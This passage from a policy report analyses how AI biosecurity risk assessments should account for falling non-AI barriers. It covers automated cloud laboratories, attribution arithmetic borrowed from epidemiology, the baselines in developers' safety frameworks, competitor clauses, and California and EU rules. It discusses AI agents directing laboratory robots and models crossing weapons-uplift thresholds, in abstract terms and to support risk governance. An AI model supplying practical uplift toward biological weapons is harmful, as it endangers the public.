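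A laboratory's software may check orders thoroughly without looking for misuse. AutoDNA simulates its machine code before running it, and Ginkgo's software rejected GPT-5's designs if the machines could not carry them out. These checks prevent mistakes, but a dangerous experiment could pass both, so a provider has to assess its purpose and biology separately. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) therefore recommends separate controls for equipment safety and for biosecurity, so that nobody presents a system for avoiding collisions as a complete biosecurity policy.

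Haibo Chen, who helped build AutoDNA, accepts that the laboratory would need more safeguards. Turner quotes him as saying it would need a dedicated biosecurity plan, with explicit human authorisation and the ability to pause experiments in progress.

### Supervised facilities and privately owned machines

When a cloud laboratory does the handling, its customers do not acquire the skill. They have access to it only as long as the provider accepts their orders, so the provider's checks become a separate barrier.

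In an invented example, a person has a 1% chance of completing a piece of laboratory work by hand. A cloud laboratory would complete the same work 60% of the time if it accepted the order, but its checks stop 99% of such orders. The person's chance of success through the laboratory is 0.01 × 0.6, or 0.6%, which is lower than by hand. If the checks stopped only half of these orders, the chance would be 30%. If the person owned equally capable machines, it would be 60%.

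A cloud laboratory could therefore make legitimate work far easier while adding little danger, but only if its checks are effective and remain so. The provider can tighten them quickly if a new risk appears, as the provider of a hosted model can, but it can also relax them to attract customers.

Nobody can add checks in this way to a machine that someone already owns. Some liquid-handling robots now cost about $16,000, and a language model can write the code to control them. The forum post's author argues that these machines still require biological knowledge, work with few other instruments and have their own hardware problems. For now, they therefore give their owners much less than a cloud laboratory would. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that securing cloud laboratories may not be enough if unregulated equipment elsewhere can do the work. An assessor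 should therefore track what privately owned machines can do separately from what cloud laboratories offer.

### What expert demonstrations show about outsiders

The GPT-5 paper has 52 authors, 46 of them at Ginkgo. They had their own laboratory, knew its weaknesses, and could change the solutions or software when something went wrong. A customer who placed an order would benefit from some of this expertise, but could not expect dozens of specialists to spend six months on a problem.

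The team also chose a problem that suited the machines. The protein glows, so its brightness could be measured for every mixture, and GPT-5 could learn from thousands of attempts without anyone examining each one. Many laboratory tasks have no such clear measurement, so this success is weak evidence that the same approach would work for them, even with experts running it.

Automating the handling of liquids may also help novices less than it seems. Most participants in the 2025 laboratory trial could already measure out liquids, yet few completed all the core tasks. A robot that did only the pipetting would make the work more consistent, but it would still carry out a bad plan. A system that also chose the reagents and corrected the plan, as AutoDNA's agents try to do, might help much more.

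Turner recommends testing what users can achieve with access to the complete system, including whether its screening catches experiments that it should stop. Neither project was such a test. Until someone runs one, assessors cannot reliably quantify how much these laboratories lower the barrier for an outsider.

Demonstrations are better evidence of what providers may sell later. GPT-5 and Ginkgo's staff worked on cell-free protein production as a research project, and Ginkgo now offers the same kind of work to outside customers at a fixed price per sample. Once experts have made a procedure reliable on their machines, a provider can sell it to people who could not have set it up themselves. The customer's lack of skill then matters much less, and the provider decides which procedures to offer and who may order them.

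## Separating AI-caused erosion from independent erosion

Engineers built Ginkgo's robots, and GPT-5 then used them to find a cheaper way of making a protein. When such work becomes easier for outsiders, an assessor must decide whether AI caused the change. *Independent erosion* is the weakening of a barrier that would have happened without AI, while *AI-caused erosion* would not have happened, or would have happened later. Automated laboratories can involve both kinds, and how much the distinction matters depends on the decision the assessment will inform.

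### Four ways a barrier can fall

- A barrier can fall without any help from AI. David Evans's team made horsepox virus in 2016 from DNA it had bought from a company, years before anyone could ask a capable language model for advice.
- Earlier AI can help to develop the tool that lowers the barrier. GPT-5's experiments produced a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein, and a laboratory that adopts the recipe can save money even if nobody there uses an AI model.
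- A tool can already exist, but outsiders may need AI to use it. Small liquid-handling robots run on code, and a language model can write that code for an owner who cannot program.
- The model under assessment can run the tool itself, as AutoDNA's agents do. Anyone assessing the language model behind those agents would have to treat the laboratory as something the model can operate.

In 2023, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* predicted two such developments in the longer term. Language models would let people instruct laboratory robots in plain language, and AI agents would break a research task into parts and direct the robots themselves.

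A single robot can fit all four descriptions. Suppose engineers design a machine and program it to carry out one procedure, with no AI involved. The manufacturer then uses an AI model to write better control software, which makes the machine cheaper. A buyer who cannot program asks a chatbot to write new procedures for it. Finally, someone connects it to a newly released model that chooses the experiments, reads the results and tries again. Listing "laboratory automation" as a trend does not show which of these changes occurred.

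Some of AI's effects on these barriers are easy to test. For example, researchers can give outsiders a robot without any AI, then with an older model, then with the new one. If people do equally well with the older model, the new one is not what makes the robot usable. It is much harder to find out how much help a tool's makers got from earlier AI, because nobody can observe how quickly they would have worked without it.

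AI may also have changed only when a barrier fell. If a laboratory service became available in 2028 instead of 2031 because of AI, then AI accounts for the lower barrier only during those three years, since the barrier would have been just as low from 2031 without AI.

By definition, only the barrier that fell without AI's help eroded independently. But a developer deciding whether to release its next model cannot undo GPT-5's recipe by withholding that model, so for this decision the recipe is a background condition, just as cheap DNA is. A change can therefore be independent of the model being assessed even if an earlier AI model contributed to it.

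### A model and robots together

Here is an invented example. Out of every thousand attempts at some piece of dangerous work, the number that succeed depends on whether people have an AI model, laboratory robots, or both:

| | Without robots | With robots |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 1 | 2 |
| With the model | 2 | 20 |

The model and the robots each add 1 success on their own, but either one adds 18 when the other is already present.

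If the AI model and the robots each eased a separate barrier, the chain model would predict 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 successes with both. The table shows 20, so each must also make the other work better. For instance, the AI model might write instructions that the robots' owners could not write themselves.

Together, the model and the robots add 19 successes. One would happen with the model alone, one with the robots alone, and 17 only when people have both. An assessor who credits the model and the robots with 18 each gets a total of 36, because this counts the 17 joint successes twice.

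Epidemiologists call this surplus of 17 the additive interaction. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, calculate it as

interaction = p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀

where p₁₁ is the risk with both causes, p₁₀ and p₀₁ are the risks with only one of them, and p₀₀ is the risk with neither. In the invented example, that is 20 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 17.

In data from 1986 on lung cancer, the risk was 1.1 per thousand for people who had neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, 6.7 for non-smokers exposed to asbestos, 9.5 for smokers without asbestos exposure and 45 for people with both. Smoking multiplied the risk by 8.6 in people without asbestos exposure and by 6.7 in people with it, but it added 8.4 cases per thousand in the first group and 38.3 in the second.

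VanderWeele and Knol conclude that removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives, although asbestos raises nonsmokers' risk by a larger ratio. An assessor who tracked only relative uplift could similarly report that a model had become less important as laboratories improved, even though the number of extra successes was rising.

### Why the shares add up to more than 100%

Most diseases have several causes that act together, so epidemiologists have had to work out what it means to attribute cases to one of them. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, call a complete set of conditions that produces a disease a "sufficient cause", and each condition in the set a component cause. In their example, a light needs power, sound wiring, a working bulb and a flipped switch, but people tend to think of the switch as the cause because it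 acts last. Similarly, if robots arrive after a model, an assessor may credit them with the whole effect because they came last.

Rothman and Greenland illustrate the arithmetic with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. The yearly rate per 100,000 people is 1 among those who neither smoke nor drink, 4 among those who only smoke, 3 among those who only drink and 12 among those who do both. If the people who do both had never smoked, their rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of their 12 cases, or 75%. If they had never drunk, their rate would have been 4, so drinking accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%. The two shares add up to 142% because some cases needed both causes.

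In these figures, smoking multiplies the risk by four whether or not a person drinks, and drinking multiplies it by three whether or not they smoke. So the shares can add up to more than 100% even when the effects of two causes simply multiply, as those of separate barriers do in the chain model. In the example of the AI model and the robots, each accounts for 18 of the 20 successes, or 90%, so the shares add up to 180%.

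Real data can also produce totals above 100%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* cites global estimates of the share of oesophageal cancer deaths attributable to each of five risk factors. Smoking accounts for 39.1% and alcohol for 31.8%, and the five shares add up to 115.8%. The paper treats this as a difficulty and divides the deaths again, attributing 41.9% to the five factors acting alone, about 33% to combinations of them and 25.4% to everything else. Rothman and Greenland see no paradox in such totals as long as readers understand that the shares overlap, and they hold that the sum has no upper limit.

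The strength of a cause can change over time even though the way it works stays the same, because its effect depends on the prevalence of the other causes it combines with in the population. In the same way, a model's uplift depends on how many people have robots.

The partner causes don't have to act at the same time. *On the evolution of concepts of causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) describes how a person might smoke from 18 to 20, work with asbestos from 45 to 65, and develop a cancer that needed both exposures. Someone could likewise learn from an AI model in one year and gain access to robots several years later. Withdrawing a hosted model when the robots appear would then be too late to stop that person, though it could still stop others.

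### An equal split

To make the shares add up to the joint gain of 19, an assessor can imagine the causes arriving one at a time. If the model comes first, it gets credit for 1 success and the robots get 18. If the robots come first, they get 1 and the model gets 18. Averaging over both orders gives each cause 9.5. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value.

In *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals for cohort and case-control studies*, Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues (2016) do the same for disease, but they remove risk factors instead of adding them. A factor's share depends on which factors they have already removed, so they average over every possible order. Ten factors can be removed in more than 3.6 million orders, so for long lists they use a random sample of orders.

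Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends the method for dividing credit for good works. He contrasts it with the counterfactual measure, which is the value of the world with a contributor minus its value without them. He argues that this measure gives paradoxical results when several parties contribute. The total of 36 in the robot example is one such result.

The Shapley value also has a weakness, because the shares depend on how an assessor lists the causes. Suppose one company makes the robots, another makes their control software, and each product is useless without the other. There are now three causes, which can arrive in six possible orders. Averaging over those orders gives each company about 6.2 successes and the model about 6.7, down from 9.5, although the same number of attempts succeed.

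### Which number to use

*Unraveling Causality* distinguishes two questions about causes, "what if?" and "why does it happen?" A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to answer the first, by estimating the difference the release will make under the conditions the developer expects while the model is in use.

In the invented example, this difference depends on how often people who make an attempt will have robots. If q is the share of attempts that involve robots, the model adds

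(1 − q) × 1 + q × 18 = 1 + 17q

successes per thousand attempts. That comes to 2.7 if robots are available in 10% of attempts, 9.5 if they are available in half, and 16.3 if they are available in 90%. The formula assumes that the people with robots are otherwise no more or less capable than the rest.

The Shapley value matches the effect of the release only when q is 50%. Suppose a developer relies on the Shapley figure of 9.5 and would accept up to 12 extra successes per thousand attempts. If robots are almost certain to be available, it would release a model that adds nearly 18. If robots will never be available and its limit is 5, it would withhold a model that adds only 1.

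The Shapley value is better suited to accountability, where someone has to divide responsibility for harm that has already happened. A regulator dividing the cost of an accident between two companies cannot charge them for 36 successes when together they added 19. An equal split is one possible rule, but arithmetic can't show whether it is fairer than the alternatives. A regulator might instead put more weight on who knew about the danger, or on who could have prevented it most cheaply. Rothman and Greenland mention that the law sometimes singles out a "proximate" cause, one more directly connected to the outcome.

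A government preparing for outbreaks needs the total success rate (20 per thousand attempts) and the number of attempts, because hospitals need the same number of beds however responsibility is divided. The total also matters when several developers can each truthfully say that their own contribution is small.

To choose between preventive measures, the government also has to know what each would achieve. Removing the model alone or the robots alone would prevent 18 of the 20 successes, so the government can start with whichever is easier to control. If nobody can recall an open-weight model, stricter customer checks at cloud laboratories may achieve most of what a recall would have. But the government cannot add the two effects together, because removing both the model and the robots would prevent 19 successes, not 36.

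### Responsibility for other people's machines

A developer could object that this method counts the risk from other companies' robots against its model. The developer does not build or sell the robots and cannot choose who uses them. On this view, the model adds 1 success, and the companies that make and operate the robots are responsible for the remaining risk.

This is a reasonable point about blame, because a cloud laboratory can see a suspicious order and refuse it, while the developer of an open-weight model may never learn of the order. But the robot company can make the same argument about the model. If we accept both arguments, each company is responsible for 1 success, and the other 17 are nobody's responsibility.

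The objection fails as a point about release. If the robots will be available to everyone who makes an attempt, releasing the model adds 18 successes, no matter who built the robots. The developer can foresee that people will have both the model and the robots, and can still decide not to release the model.

Assessors also count other people's actions when those actions are reassuring. They may rely on DNA companies to screen orders, or on cloud laboratories to check customers. An assessor who includes other companies' safeguards in the forecast has no good reason to leave out their machines. If everyone who makes an attempt could otherwise use robots, but checks will stop nine in ten of those people, then q is 10%, and the model adds 2.7 successes instead of 18.

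The reply covers only combinations that a developer could reasonably foresee, because nobody can list every future invention that might make a model more dangerous. Developers could foresee the combination with robots, since in 2023 *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* described language models directing them. It also pointed out that language models could combine with biological design tools. Language models might give more people access to existing capabilities, while design tools might increase the harm that experts could do. Together they might put the greater harm within reach of many more people.

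Counting foreseeable combinations doesn't always favour caution. A model that helps novices run a laboratory may also help a small hospital or university do useful research, and those benefits depend on the same robots. A developer who counts the extra danger should also count these benefits.

### Counting robots as an independent trend

An assessor can reasonably list laboratory automation among the trends that could weaken today's barriers, as Li and colleagues do. But it would be a mistake to exclude automation's effects from an assessment of AI because automation is a separate trend. An assessor who did so would calculate the model's uplift without robots and report an uplift of 1 instead of 18. That figure would be wrong even if AI had played no part in developing the robots, because an independent trend still changes how much the model adds.

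Holding the number of robots constant introduces a further error if AI helped to develop them. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) discusses risk factors that affect one another. A better diet, for example, may prevent some strokes directly and others by lowering blood pressure, so an analysis that holds blood pressure constant misses part of the diet's effect. In the same way, a newly released model might help companies to build more robots, and that increase would be part of the model's effect.

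Suppose robots would be available in 20% of attempts if the developer held the model back, and in 50% if it released the model. Without the release, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 attempts per thousand succeed. With the release, 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 11 succeed, so the release adds 9.8 successes per thousand attempts.

An assessor who assumes robot availability stays at 20% with or without the release gets 4.4, less than half the true figure. One who wrongly assumes it would reach 50% even without the release gets 9.5, which is nearly right. For this release, forecasting robot availability correctly matters far more than identifying why it rises.

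Whether automation is labeled AI-caused or independent matters more when robots are dangerous on their own. Suppose that robots without the model gave 10 successes instead of 2, and that everyone who made an attempt had both the robots and the model. If the robots would have existed anyway, AI would account for 10 of the 20 successes. If they would not have existed without AI, AI would account for 19. A government that treats AI-driven automation as independent will therefore underestimate how much danger slower AI development would prevent.

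Some assessors might instead try to find AI's share by subtraction. Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute from the 1970s, when scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work caused as much as 40% of cancer. Critics added up the shares for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and replied that the remainder was too small for this to be true. Their reply assumed that each case had only one cause. An assessor makes the same assumption by crediting most of the fall in a barrier to robots, cheaper DNA and outsourcing, and giving AI whatever is left. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* gives a similar example, in which people take an estimate that known risk factors account for about 25% of breast cancer to mean that the other 75% has no known cause.

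Which cause looks important also depends on which one varies. Rothman and Greenland describe a breed of fowl that develops yellow legs, but only if it eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds will think the colour is genetic, while a farmer who feeds this one breed different kinds of corn will attribute it to diet. Researchers who tested one old model every year as laboratories improved would be in the second farmer's position. If the model's uplift rose from 1 to 18 successes, they could rightly attribute the rise to the laboratories, but 18 of the final year's 20 successes would still depend on people having the model.

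## What developers and laws compare a model with

Uplift is a difference between two situations, so a developer that reports it has to choose what to compare its model with, such as what people can do today without the model or what they could do in some earlier year. Most large developers state this choice in a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them.

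### Fixed and moving baselines

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. A model counts as "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help towards creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to those tools. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing such a model. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the baseline is close to a world without capable chatbots.

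According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, Anthropic's May 2025 policy compared what attackers could achieve with a model to what they could achieve with "2023-level online resources". The policy assumed that the attackers had money and up to a year to spend, but no expertise. Anthropic adopted a new policy in February 2026, so this comparison describes its earlier rules.

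The Forum is an industry body to which all the companies in this table belong. The table gives their wording from 2025.

| Developer | Date of text | Comparison for weapons risks | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Tools available in 2021 | Fixed |
| Anthropic | May 2025, since replaced | Online resources of 2023 | Fixed |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Tools and information available now, including open-weight models | Moving |
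| Meta | February 2025 | Existing tools and resources, including other frontier models | Moving |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Other public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Moving |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | None stated in its biological threshold | Unclear |

OpenAI's entry may change. In August 2026 the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still rated the company's new model, Astra, under the existing thresholds.

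The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes drawbacks of both kinds of baseline. A fixed year gives every model the same test. It also prevents what the Forum's biosafety brief calls a "shifting goalpost", where each new model seems to add little because ordinary resources have improved too. But a fixed baseline doesn't account for changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI. The Forum also worries that a developer that keeps an old standard could fall behind less careful rivals.

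A moving baseline keeps up with such changes but allows "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk add up to a large one. A single irresponsible release can also raise the baseline for every other developer.

Some documents use both a fixed and a moving comparison. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet new laws, the lowest risk tier for weapons covers models that offer little beyond "publicly available information or search engines", with no date given. The next tier compares models with the tools of 2021. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, whether a model is High, and therefore needs safeguards, depends on the comparison with 2021. But when OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose, which influences how strong the safeguards have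 to be.

### How small steps add up

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, distinguishes a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper finds that developers don't consistently say which baseline they use. It warns that with post-AI baselines, each model may appear safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable.

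The three-barrier example from earlier illustrates this, with a laboratory chance of 0.01 and a 0.5 chance of acquiring the materials. Suppose five developers release models one after another, and each model raises the knowledge chance by 0.12. Each developer is willing to release a model that adds up to 10 successes per 10,000 attempts.

| Best model available | Knowledge chance | Successes per 10,000 attempts | Added to the previous model | Added to no AI |
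|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 10 | | |
| First | 0.32 | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 0.44 | 22 | 6 | 12 |
| Third | 0.56 | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Fourth | 0.68 | 34 | 6 | 24 |
| Fifth | 0.80 | 40 | 6 | 30 |

All five models pass when compared with a post-AI baseline, but only the first passes when compared with a pre-AI baseline. Together they add 30 successes, three times the number any of the developers would accept from one model.

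Falling barriers make the problem worse. If the chance of success in the laboratory has risen to 0.04 by the time the fifth model is ready, that model would add 24 successes beyond the fourth. It would fail even against the post-AI baseline, and its developer would hold it back. But the four models already released would now add 96 successes, up from 24 before the laboratory work became easier. Holding back the fifth model would keep the total from reaching 120 but would not reduce the 96.

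Comparison with a pre-AI baseline would also have stopped the release of the second, third and fourth models. It would not have stopped the first, which added 6 successes on the day of its release and now adds 24. A fixed baseline therefore limits how much risk can build up from one model to the next, but it doesn't account for a single model's risk growing after its assessment.

### Clauses about competitors

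Some frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards when a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones. OpenAI's 2025 framework permits this if the company can rigorously confirm what the rival has done. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a similar clause, on the grounds that the company would add little to the risk. Anthropic promised that if it used the clause, it would press the US government for regulation. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It dropped that sentence in September 2025, but still allowed itself to adjust security if publicly available models with similar capabilities had weaker protection.

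Safeguards are expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. This spending may add very little safety if attackers use a rival's unprotected model instead.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research institute GovAI, examines whether companies could apply such clauses correctly. A company would have to establish that the rival's model has crossed a threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. Developers find it hard to assess even their own models, and rivals keep some safeguards secret.

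The last judgement is the hardest. For misuse, Williams and colleagues list conditions under which the total risk would stay the same:

- Attackers know about the rival's model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing by using both models together.

They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths may do more harm together. Their point about switching is especially relevant when the rival's model is open-weight, since running one may take hardware and skill that a person with a chatbot account does not have. A company that relaxed the safeguards on its hosted model because of an open-weight rival could therefore help people who would never have used the rival's model.

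Even if companies judged each case correctly, the least responsible developer could set the standard for all of them. Williams and colleagues remark that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They also point to a legal risk, since a company that recognised a danger, introduced safeguards and then weakened them would find it hard to argue later that the harm was unforeseeable. They criticise what the clauses allow, but give no example of a company that has used one.

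None of OpenAI's conditions covers later changes in other barriers. The company could correctly decide that relaxing its safeguards adds little risk while laboratory work is difficult. If that work became easier, both models would add more risk, but the clause does not require OpenAI to restore the safeguards.

A common standard would reduce the need for such clauses. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI called for one in November 2026, citing the competitive disadvantage of pausing the training and testing of its most capable models that September.

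### Whether the year applies to laboratories

A baseline of 2021 or 2023 could cover only the information people had that year, or also the laboratories they had. Anthropic's phrase "online resources" pointed to information. OpenAI's word "tools" is less clear, since a tool might be a search engine or a liquid-handling robot.

The difference can be large. Suppose the laboratory chance in the example was 0.01 in 2021 and is 0.1 now, and a model raises the knowledge chance from 0.2 to 0.8. In the last row, rival models already give people a knowledge chance of 0.7.

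| What the assessor holds at 2021 levels | Success without the model | Success with the model | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and laboratories, for everyone | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Information only | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Information and laboratories, but only for people without the model | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.039 |
| Nothing | 0.035 | 0.04 | 0.005 |

All four figures describe the same model on the same day. The 0.003 comes from assuming that everyone still works in a 2021 laboratory, so it leaves out any automation since then, whether ten months' worth or ten years' worth. The 0.039 counts laboratory improvements as part of the model's effect, although the model did not cause them.

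The other two figures are more useful. The 0.03 is what knowledge from AI, whether this model or its rivals, adds under the laboratory conditions people actually have. The 0.005 is what releasing this model adds when rival models are already available. Publishing only the 0.005 would hide the accumulated effect of AI, while publishing only the 0.03 would overstate what the developer could prevent by withholding its model. Publishing both would make the developer's baselines clear, as the workshop paper recommends. For an open-weight model, the developer would also have to calculate both figures using the laboratory chance expected later in the model's period of use.

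OpenAI's higher "Critical" level in biology has no baseline year. A model can reach it by completing the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention, when connected to suitable tools and equipment. Whether a model can do this depends on what equipment exists. If later machines did not need the human help that AutoDNA needed, an old model could reach Critical without any change to its weights. OpenAI would respond to a Critical model by halting further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, but the halt would not affect copies of a model it had already published.

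OpenAI's test for which dangers to track has a similar problem. The harm must be "net new", meaning that people cannot currently cause it with existing tools and resources unless they have frontier AI. OpenAI gives tools "available as of 2021" as an example. If that date is binding, later improvements in laboratories do not affect the test. If "existing" means existing today, a danger could drop off the list once some people could cause it without AI. As the worked example showed, that may be when a model helps everyone else most.

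OpenAI also relied on present barriers when its 2025 framework moved nuclear weapons from the main list to a list of subjects for further research. It pointed to classified knowledge, the difficulty of obtaining fissile material and specialised equipment, and the fact that nobody can fully study the question outside a classified setting. It did not say how long these barriers should hold. The reasoning is still stronger for nuclear weapons than it would be for biology, because controls on fissile material have a long record.

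### Acting before the evidence is complete

Developers now sometimes apply strict safeguards before they know whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its "ASL-3" protections, though Williams and colleagues recount that the company had not yet determined whether the model required them. That July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

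OpenAI did the same for cyberattacks in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met its Critical threshold. It paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Twenty-five days later, with more evidence, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, so its caution had kept it from relying on an estimate that was too low.

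A developer may rate a model High in biology simply as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model helps novices substantially. Assessors should therefore not cite such a rating as proof that laboratory skill has stopped being a barrier.

Developers could apply the same caution to barriers. A developer that cannot rule out that laboratory work will become much easier while a model is in use could assess the model as if that had already happened. The cases above involved uncertainty about what the model could do, but a wrong assumption about laboratories can distort estimated uplift just as much, and the error lasts longer for an open-weight model.

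### California and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model might do so by giving expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, among other ways.

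The law excludes information that a model outputs if people can find it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a large general-purpose AI model. The exclusion covers more information as books, papers and websites improve, but a developer cannot claim it just because a rival's model gives the same answer. This may leave a gap, because someone could make a model's answers publicly accessible by posting them on an ordinary website.

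The exclusion also covers only information. A model that coaches someone through a procedure or directs laboratory machines does more than repeat a public text, and a developer would find it harder to exclude that help.

The word "foreseeable" could matter more for falling barriers than the exclusion does. The idea of language models directing laboratory robots dates from at least 2023, so a developer that publishes weights in 2026 could have trouble claiming that the combination was unforeseeable. Courts and regulators would have to settle how far ahead a developer has to look.

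In the European Union, a voluntary code of practice helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Williams and colleagues find that the code apparently lets developers compare their model with open models when deciding how securely to protect it, but that it is less clear whether they may do so when deciding on safeguards against misuse.

The code requires developers who sign it to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. This forecast is only about models, so a developer could get it right and still be badly wrong about how easy laboratory work will be by then.

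OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both its public summary for the code and its framework under the California law, comes closer to addressing the problem. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it documents its justification and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification may no longer hold. A developer that relied on the difficulty of laboratory work could list the availability of an automated service that removes this difficulty as one of those conditions. Readers would then know which barrier the judgement depended on and what would make the judgement out of date.

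### How long an assessment lasts

For models covered by the EU's rules, OpenAI updates its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". OpenAI's examples are further training that changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that raise the risk, and a serious incident. The general rule is broad enough to include cheaper laboratory work, though the examples don't mention it.

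OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. The first exception works poorly when barriers to weapons fall, because that can make a model more dangerous while its capabilities stay the same. Someone at OpenAI would have to notice that the barriers had fallen and invoke the general rule.

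The company reviews the framework at least once a year. It may also run lighter evaluations at other times, for instance if it has reason to believe a model's risk profile has materially changed.

A developer can also apply one model's assessment to later models. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, models that OpenAI derives from one it judged to be below High ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe their capabilities have increased significantly. This avoids repeated testing of nearly identical models. But if barriers had fallen since the original test, OpenAI could apply the old judgement to a new model without anyone rechecking those barriers.

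### What happened with gpt-oss

OpenAI treats publishing a model's weights as a change that can require a new assessment. Its framework calls for testers to retrain the model if attackers will be able to. OpenAI's researchers did this before the company published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, fine-tuning the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cyberattacks.

The retrained model performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged below High in both areas. The researchers also compared it with other developers' open-weight models and concluded that it might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models, but would not substantially advance them.

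These comparisons use both kinds of baseline. High is defined relative to a 2021 baseline, and the competing open-weight models were those available in the summer of 2025. Retraining the model was a serious attempt to anticipate what users would do to it, and testing only the published version would have given much weaker evidence.

The tests could only use the equipment and software available at the time. OpenAI says that its evaluations use the best "presently-available" software around a model, and it treats any single capability measurement as a lower bound. The results also reflect the other barriers at the time. A model is High only if its help enables novices to create a threat, and whether it does depends on what else they lack. If laboratory work became easy to order, a model that was below High in 2025 might reach it with the same weights.

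A moving baseline makes the 2025 decision look safer every year as better open-weight models come out, even if the total help available to attackers is rising.

### "We can reassess later"

A developer could agree and reply that it will reassess its models when barriers fall. For a hosted model, this is a good answer if someone monitors the barriers and the developer decides in advance what change would trigger a review. The developer must also be willing to restrict a product that people pay for.

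The reply becomes weaker once an open-weight model can do the same things. Suppose a company releases a hosted model in January 2027 and open-weight models match it nine months later. If a laboratory barrier falls in 2029, the company can withdraw its model, but anyone who can run an open one will still have equivalent help. Withdrawal would then mainly stop people who cannot or will not switch. There may be many of them, as Williams and colleagues' doubts about switching suggest, but the company can no longer undo most of what the technology has made possible.

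How soon this happens depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones, which can differ between tasks. On the biology questions mentioned earlier, gpt-oss-120b nearly matched OpenAI's best closed model, so the lag for that kind of help was already close to zero in August 2025. The lag could be much longer for directing laboratory machines over many days, which requires different abilities. An assessor needs to know the lag for the capability that matters to the weapon, because a general ranking of models may give the wrong figure.

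The reply fails for published weights, because nobody can recall the copies. A new assessment could still help the developer decide about its next release, and could lead governments to strengthen other barriers, for example by requiring cloud laboratories to check their customers. Those measures depend on people outside the company, who may act slowly or not at all. The developer's own last chance to limit the harm is before it publishes the weights, when it has to predict the barriers its users will later face.

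## How to project barriers over a model's period of use

Most barriers lack a long series of measurements to extrapolate from, so assessors often rely on experts' forecasts, some of which are now old enough to check.

### Expert forecasts about AI

The larger survey with results close to Righetti's is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

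The institute then described 13 things AI models might be able to do by early 2026 and asked how each would change that figure. In one scenario, a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the troubleshooting questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, and the median rose to 1.5%. In another, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living virus, and the median was 1.25%.

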